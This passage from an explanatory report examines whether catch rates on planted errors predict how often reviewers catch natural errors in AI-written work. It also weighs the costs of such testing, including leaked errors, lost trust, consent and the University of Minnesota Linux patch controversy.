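There is also reason to doubt that these results apply to human review, because the correlations come from tests that the models wrote while looking at correct code. When a model saw only the faulty version, it sometimes took the fault for the intended behaviour. In one case, a function was supposed to treat two pieces of text with the same letters as equal, but it reported them as different if the program stored them differently. A model that saw the faulty function wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues found that mutation scores can't be used in this situation, because computing them requires tests that the original code passes. An analyst reviewing an AI draft also usually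 sees only the version with the error.

### Planted errors and real errata in scientific papers

Scientific papers allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have tested AI reviewers both on errors they planted and on errors that led to corrections or retractions. OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from a University of Chicago group, caught 71.6 per cent of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues planted when it ran on GPT-5.5.

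In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from real errors. They collected withdrawn papers and critical comments from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research. They kept only papers from 2024 or later with errors that a reader could identify from the paper itself and that its authors had acknowledged. This left 91 errors in 83 papers; 59 of the errors had led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors. Only 6.1 per cent of the errors o3 reported were among the 91, although some of the others may have been genuine errors that nobody had acknowledged.

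Differences between the systems tested could explain why AI reviewers caught planted errors more than three times as often as real ones. The systems were about a year apart, and the choice of system alone can produce a gap that large. Of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues planted, the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 26.5 per cent, and a small Google model with a single prompt caught 14.7 per cent.

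The errors were also of different types. In SPOT, 37 of the 91 were mistakes in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 were inconsistent data. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in text and formulas but not in images. In four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6 per cent of SPOT's equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated images, so it would have scored much higher on a test without image errors. SPOT doesn't have the natural mix either, because Son and colleagues removed many duplicated images to keep them from dominating the benchmark.

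Newer results on SPOT are far higher. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested a Google system, PAT, on 29 of the equation and proof errors. PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones and then combines the results:

| | Errors | Best system | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted by a model | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
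| Son and colleagues | Real, all types in SPOT | o3 | 21.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Real, equations and proofs only | PAT with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own found 55.2 per cent of the 29 errors. Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the 21.1 per cent for o3, but that figure covers all types of error, including those in images. The scoring also differed, since Son and colleagues required a model to report the right location, while Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of the error and had a person check every grade. The retractions may also have appeared in the newer model's training data. With only 29 errors, the Wilson interval for PAT runs from 74 to 96 per cent.

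AI reviewers seem either much worse or somewhat better at finding real errors than planted ones, depending on which two rows one compares. The comparison therefore gives no general correction that an organisation could apply to its own catch rate on planted errors.

### One reviewer tested on both kinds of error

A fairer test would give the same reviewer planted and natural errors in the same kind of work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) comes close to this by testing an AI checker for published AI papers. The checker found 60.0 per cent of 90 planted mistakes. On 60 unaltered papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and researchers confirmed that 263 (83.2 per cent) were real. But nobody knows how many real mistakes it missed. If it also caught 60 per cent of the natural mistakes, the papers would contain about 438, or about seven per paper, but this estimate assumes that the planted catch rate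 holds for natural mistakes and so can't be evidence that it does.

Dong used the same AI auditor on planted errors in datasets and natural errors in programs. It flagged 65 of the 140 faulty datasets (46 per cent) and 30.0 per cent of the faulty programs. The gap could come from the difference between data and code.

The best comparison is probably in *RTLReviewBench*, where AI reviewers caught 98 per cent of inserted bugs and 94 per cent of natural ones in the same chip designs. The catch rates seem close, but the reviewers missed natural bugs about three times as often. A company that used the inserted bugs to predict how many faults would get through would have expected about a third of the true number.

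No published study seems to report how often the same people catch planted and natural errors in AI-generated work. Airport screeners who caught more of the fake weapons projected into X-ray images also did better in covert tests, but the items in those tests were planted too.

### How an organisation can check transfer itself

The most direct check is to review a random sample of the approved work a second time. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 AI-written briefs, corrects a natural error in 60 of them and approves the other 940 unchanged. An expert then checks a random 200 of the approved briefs against the filings and finds an error in 12, or 6 per cent. That suggests about 56 errors in all 940. If no brief has more than one error, the team caught 60 out of about 116, or 52 per cent.

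The team caught 65 per cent of planted errors and about 52 per cent of natural ones, which suggests that catch rates on planted errors don't fully hold for natural ones. But because of chance in the sample, the natural catch rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 65 per cent, so even 200 careful reviews don't quite establish the 13-point gap.

The expert will also miss some errors. If the expert catches only 80 per cent of the errors in the sample, the team missed about 70 errors instead of 56, and its natural catch rate is 46 per cent. The manager could plant errors in the sample to measure the expert's catch rate, although that again assumes that planted errors resemble natural ones. It also helps to mix in the original versions of some briefs that the team corrected, without telling the expert which are which, because the expert may otherwise trust the team's approval.

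This check takes a lot of expert time when errors are rare. If 1 brief in 100 has an error and the team catches half of these errors, about 1 approved brief in 200 is wrong. The expert would have to check about 4,000 approved briefs to find 20 missed errors. An organisation can reduce this number by sampling more heavily from work where errors are common, such as briefs on companies with unusual accounts, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall rate.

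Errors that turn up later in use take less work to collect, but they give only an upper limit on the natural catch rate. Suppose the team caught 60 natural errors, and clients later report errors in 25 of the approved briefs. The team missed at least 25 errors, so its natural catch rate is at most 60 out of 85, or 71 per cent. The natural rate could therefore match a planted catch rate of 65 per cent, but it could also be lower, because clients may have overlooked many more errors. If clients had reported errors in 60 briefs, the natural catch rate would be at most 50 per cent, and the manager would have good reason to think the planted errors were too easy to catch.

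Reported errors can also serve as new test material. The manager can give the original faulty draft to an analyst who hasn't seen it, much as NASA experimenters put known defects back into requirements documents. These errors are as realistic as possible because the AI model made them. If the collection includes only errors that someone noticed, they will still be easier to catch than natural errors in general, so it should also include errors from the second review.

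A manager who only wants to compare reviewers can accept planted catch rates that are too high, as long as they are too high by a similar amount for everyone. To check this, the manager can rank the reviewers by their catch rates on planted errors and then on natural ones, and see whether the rankings agree. Software researchers make similar comparisons when they test methods for deciding which automated tests to run first. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) suggests that these methods may perform differently on real faults and on mutants, which are planted faults, because mutants can be spread more evenly through a program. Likewise, a reviewer who reads only the first page closely will look better on planted errors if the manager puts most of them there.

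Rankings of analysts by catch rate are unreliable when each analyst has had only a few errors to catch. Suppose the analysts' true catch rates average 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each analyst is exactly as good at catching natural errors as planted ones. With ten errors of each kind per analyst, the expected correlation between the two measured rates is only about 0.33, because chance affects both. With 50 of each kind, it is about 0.71. A low correlation in a small test is therefore weak evidence that catch rates on planted errors don't hold for natural ones, and most organisations would have to collect results for years before they could compare individual analysts this way.

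## What planting costs in time, leaked errors and trust

An organisation can get a more reliable estimate of how often reviewers catch errors by planting more of them, but each one takes staff time, and any that reviewers miss could reach a client. Reviewers may also come to distrust sound work or their employer.

### The cost in time

Suppose a company has eight people who review 600 AI-written items a day, at five minutes each. That is 3,000 minutes of review, or a little over six hours per person. The company plants errors in 12 of the items, and each one adds about eight minutes of work on average:

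| Task | Minutes per planted error |
|---|---|
| Making, checking and registering the error | 3 |
| Extra review time to describe and correct it | 2 |
| Reporting the result to the reviewer | 1 |
| Tracing and withdrawing missed errors (6 minutes each, for a third of them) | 2 |
| Total | 8 |

The 12 planted errors therefore take 96 minutes a day, or about 3 per cent of review time. Three minutes is enough to make an error only if an AI model writes it and a person checks it. If an expert needs 30 minutes to write each one by hand, the daily total rises to 420 minutes, or 14 per cent.

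Reviewers may also slow down on genuine items because any item could be a test. If they take 10 per cent longer over everything, that adds 300 minutes a day, about three times as much as the planted errors themselves. Together, the planted errors and the slowdown would take 396 minutes a day, which is longer than each of the eight reviewers works. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but the company could measure the slowdown by starting the scheme in some teams before others and comparing their review times.

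The slowdown of 30 seconds per item is worthwhile if the reviewer uses the time to open the source document, but not if they use it to look for signs of tampering. Warier reviewers may also raise more false alarms. If they wrongly flag another 29 items a day and a colleague spends ten minutes on each, that adds 290 minutes of work a day.

Planting fewer errors may not save much. Going from 12 a day to six saves 48 minutes, but reviewers will probably be just as wary, because they know that any item could be a test. Results also take twice as long. In the earlier example, comparing analysts with and without a checklist took 312 planted errors, which is 26 working days at 12 a day and 52 at six.

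### Whether reviewers have time to spare

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied records for 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review).

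Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

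These figures suggest that reviewers had little spare capacity for careful work. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. But reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and they may have had less to add once an AI tool had commented. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though they point out that this measure misses many defects. Planted errors could show whether reviewers read carefully before approving without comment, but reviewers would have had to find time to check the changes containing them.

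A catch rate also leaves out work that nobody reviews. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors in the pull requests they review, and errors are equally common in the rest, then reviewing 89 per cent of pull requests catches 53 per cent of all errors. Reviewing 68 per cent catches only 41 per cent, though the measured catch rate is the same.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter at one company. People reviewed about 80 per cent of those with no detected AI use throughout the period. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the data by contributor removed the gap. The number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell for pull requests of every type. The company had unusually generous AI budgets, so review may hold up better elsewhere.

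He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. In the example of 600 items, exempting 80 low-risk ones would free 400 minutes a day, enough to offset the time the scheme takes. The company would have to accept that nobody would then catch the natural errors in those 80.

### When leaked errors outweigh the benefit

A holding queue should stop an escaped plant from reaching anyone, but sometimes it will fail. The company can compare the harm from such leaks with the harm that planting prevents:

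harm from leaks = planted errors × share missed × share not withdrawn × average harm of a leak

harm prevented = natural errors × rise in catch rate × average harm of a natural error

If reviewers miss a third of the 12 errors planted each day, and one withdrawal in 100 fails, 0.04 planted errors leak a day, or ten in a year of 250 working days. If 2 per cent of the 600 items contain a natural error and planting raises the catch rate by five percentage points, reviewers catch an extra 0.6 natural errors a day, or 150 a year. Planting then does more good than harm if the average leak is less than 15 times as harmful as the average natural error.

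When natural errors are rare, planting can leak more errors than it prevents. If only one item in 1,000 contains a natural error, the same rise in the catch rate prevents 7.5 errors a year, fewer than the ten leaks. Nobody seems to have tested whether planting produces the five-point rise. If it doesn't make reviewers more alert, planting prevents harm only when the company acts on the results, for example by giving reviewers more time, while the leaks can start on the first day.

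Before it plants any real errors, the company can test its withdrawal system by inserting harmless changes, such as an extra space, and withdrawing them. If one withdrawal in 100 fails, the chance that 300 in a row succeed is only 5 per cent. Testing 300 withdrawals at 12 a day takes 25 working days.

Planting mild errors may be a reasonable substitute for planting dangerous ones in live work, because people in the small experiments on patient messages and code missed serious errors about as often as minor ones.

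### Lost trust in sound output

Reviewers who keep coming across planted errors may start to reject good AI output or redo it themselves. If they redo six good items a day at half an hour each, that takes another 180 minutes.

The evidence on this is indirect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, describe an experiment carried out at Microsoft Research with 577 American adults. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers had arranged for one, three or five of them to be wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 whenever it succeeded. A higher bid meant that they expected the tool to work:

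| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Break-even bid at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the break-even amount, which is the most a participant could pay without expecting to lose money if the tool kept failing at the same rate. This amount falls by 44 per cent from the top row to the bottom, while the bids fall by only 22 per cent. Participants relied less on the tool after seeing more errors, but they didn't overreact to the extra ones. Even those who saw a single error bid well below the break-even amount, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

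Planting errors in 12 of 600 items raises the error rate by two percentage points. That is far less than the gaps between these groups, so the loss of trust would probably be smaller. Debriefed reviewers also know that the AI model didn't make the planted errors. But Anthis and colleagues measured whether people chose to use a tool, not whether a reviewer accepts a sound draft.

An occasional error may do little damage to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated the reliability of an assistant with a mixed record at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for a helpful assistant and 2.5 for an unhelpful one.

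### The flawed Linux patches

The participants in the diagram experiment had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without getting their agreement or debriefing them afterwards. Wu and Lu wanted to know whether someone could get harmful code past the developers' review. Using false names, they submitted small changes, called patches, some of which were deliberately flawed.

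The test measured very little. According to a statement by the programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the resulting paper, three of the patches were faulty and the developers accepted none of them. The developers rejected these patches for various reasons, not necessarily because they had spotted the faults. Even if all three rejections were catches, the Wilson interval for the catch rate would be 44 to 100 per cent.

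The developers' anger peaked in April 2021, when the same research group sent more poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable version, took them for another test and banned the whole university from contributing. He objected that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on", in a message reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux kernel dev bans University of Minnesota for sending malicious patches* (2021). The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says the group sent the new patches in good faith. After the secret test, the developers could no longer tell the group's honest mistakes from deliberate ones.

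Other objections concerned consent and the lack of any check on the researchers. Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, wrote that the developers "are not test subjects" (TechRadar, *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*). The university's ethics board decided that the project wasn't research on people, but only after the patches had gone out. Ts'o (2021), another kernel developer, argued that this left the university with no control over such behaviour, so a university-wide ban might be the only answer.

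The university suspended the research on the day it learned of the ban, and Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper. The developers still had to review the university's past contributions. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that they re-examined 435, found 349 correct and had to fix 39. Most of the others no longer mattered or had already been fixed. Kees Cook, who announced these results, later distinguished the deliberate flaws from the unintentional ones in a reply to another developer (2021), and conceded that an earlier message could have been clearer about this.

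This second look at approved work probably revealed more about the kernel's review than the secret test did, because it found natural errors that reviewers had let through. But it covered only one university's contributions and took time the developers had not planned to spend.

### What agreed testing would have required

In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu (2021) write that they should have sought the community leaders' approval of their goals and methods beforehand. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* are stricter, requiring researchers who want to test how developers behave to fully disclose the research to each individual involved and get their explicit agreement. Developers who accept patches from strangers have agreed to receive good-faith contributions, not deliberately flawed ones.

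For a live test, developers could perhaps have agreed to receive some flawed patches over six months without knowing which ones. Someone they trusted would have kept a list and stopped any that passed review, and the researchers would have debriefed everyone afterwards. The conference's committee preferred an experiment on a simulated project, which it believed would have been at least as valuable scientifically and much less risky.

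Unlike an outside researcher, an employer pays for the reviewers' time and can control what work is released. But its staff may find it hard to refuse to take part, so a signed consent form is weak evidence that they agree. Giving notice of the scheme and letting staff or their representatives negotiate its terms would be more meaningful, though it would make the test somewhat less realistic. The notice should explain roughly how many errors to expect, who will see the results, how long the company will keep them, and whether they can affect anyone's pay or job.

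### Individual scores, morale and records

Staff may feel anxious if they think someone could trick them at any moment. Hunter and colleagues advise employers to monitor how reliance drills affect mental health and morale, but nobody seems to have published measurements. The effect probably depends a lot on what happens to people who miss an error.

Using the scores for discipline would often punish reviewers for bad luck. In a month of 20 working days, the eight reviewers see 240 planted errors, or 30 each. Suppose all eight have the same true catch rate of two-thirds, and the company warns anyone who catches fewer than half in a month. There is an 84 per cent chance that at least one of them will get a warning during the year.

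The threat of discipline also distorts the results. Reviewers who fear a low score can protect themselves by flagging anything doubtful, or by swapping tips with colleagues about what planted errors look like. A reviewer who recognises a planted error from a clue in the file has a good reason not to report the clue.

Pooling the scores avoids most of these problems and makes the catch rate more precise. Managers can see the pooled rate for each type of error, while each reviewer sees only their own results. But a manager may then not notice a reviewer who needs help. The company could let a trainer see individual results over a longer period, as long as the trainer has no say in pay or dismissal.

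The records can also be used against the employer. Suppose a company finds that its reviewers catch only 35 per cent of planted errors and changes nothing, and a natural error later harms a client. The client's lawyers could use the results to argue that the company knew its review was weak. Some managers may therefore prefer not to test at all, or may plant easy errors to get a comfortable score. Hunter and colleagues also see incentives to test, since insurers typically charge less when an organisation manages its risks well. The company is better placed if it decides in advance how it will respond to a low catch rate, such as by adding a second reviewer, and records that it has done so.

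### Moving the test out of live work

A separate test environment removes the risk of leaks, and staff can know when they are taking a test. Each planted error takes more staff time, because the five minutes of review no longer produce anything the company can use. Without the two minutes for tracing missed errors, the total is 11 minutes per error, or 132 minutes a day for 12 errors. But reviewers have no reason to slow down on live items that they know contain no planted errors, so the whole scheme could take a third of the 396 minutes.

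Because reviewers know they are being tested, the results may overstate how well they do when they are busy. A company could test the most dangerous types of error this way and plant only mild ones in live work. If reviewers do well in the test environment but miss similar mild errors in live work, they probably need more time rather than more training.
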